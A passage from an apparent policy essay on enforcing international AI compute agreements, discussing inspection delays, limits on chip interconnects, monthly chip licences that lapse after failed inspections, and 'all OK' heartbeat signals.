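Once the model exists, its owner can copy it and send it anywhere, so seizing the chips won't undo the violation. Late discovery may still deter a state that fears sanctions or wants others to keep trusting it, but it is unlikely to deter one that expects a decisive advantage from the model or is ready to abandon the agreement openly.

Continuous monitoring would shorten the 30-day wait for an inspection, but not the time governments need to decide what to do. Johnston and Warner make the same point about burglar alarms, which don't need to be instant unless someone can respond instantly. Slowing the violator down would also help. Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting the data links between groups of, say, 128 chips, so that the groups could still run a model to answer users' questions but couldn't efficiently train a large model together. Ansari warns that such limits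 are becoming less effective, since one project has trained a model on computers that exchanged updates only once every 38 minutes.

States could also agree in advance on the response to a failed inspection. If chips need a new licence every month, as in Petrie's off-switch design, the licensing authority could renew it only after a satisfactory inspection. Chips would then stop within a month of a failed inspection, without any further political decision. Johnston and Warner recommend a similar arrangement for alarms. Because an attacker can easily block a warning, the device instead regularly sends a secret "all OK" signal, and a missing signal indicates trouble.

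This arrangement makes prevention and detection depend on each other. An owner who has disabled the licence check can ignore a failed inspection. But if disabling the check requires opening the casings of thousands of chips, the owner has to hide the damage from inspectors until training is finished.
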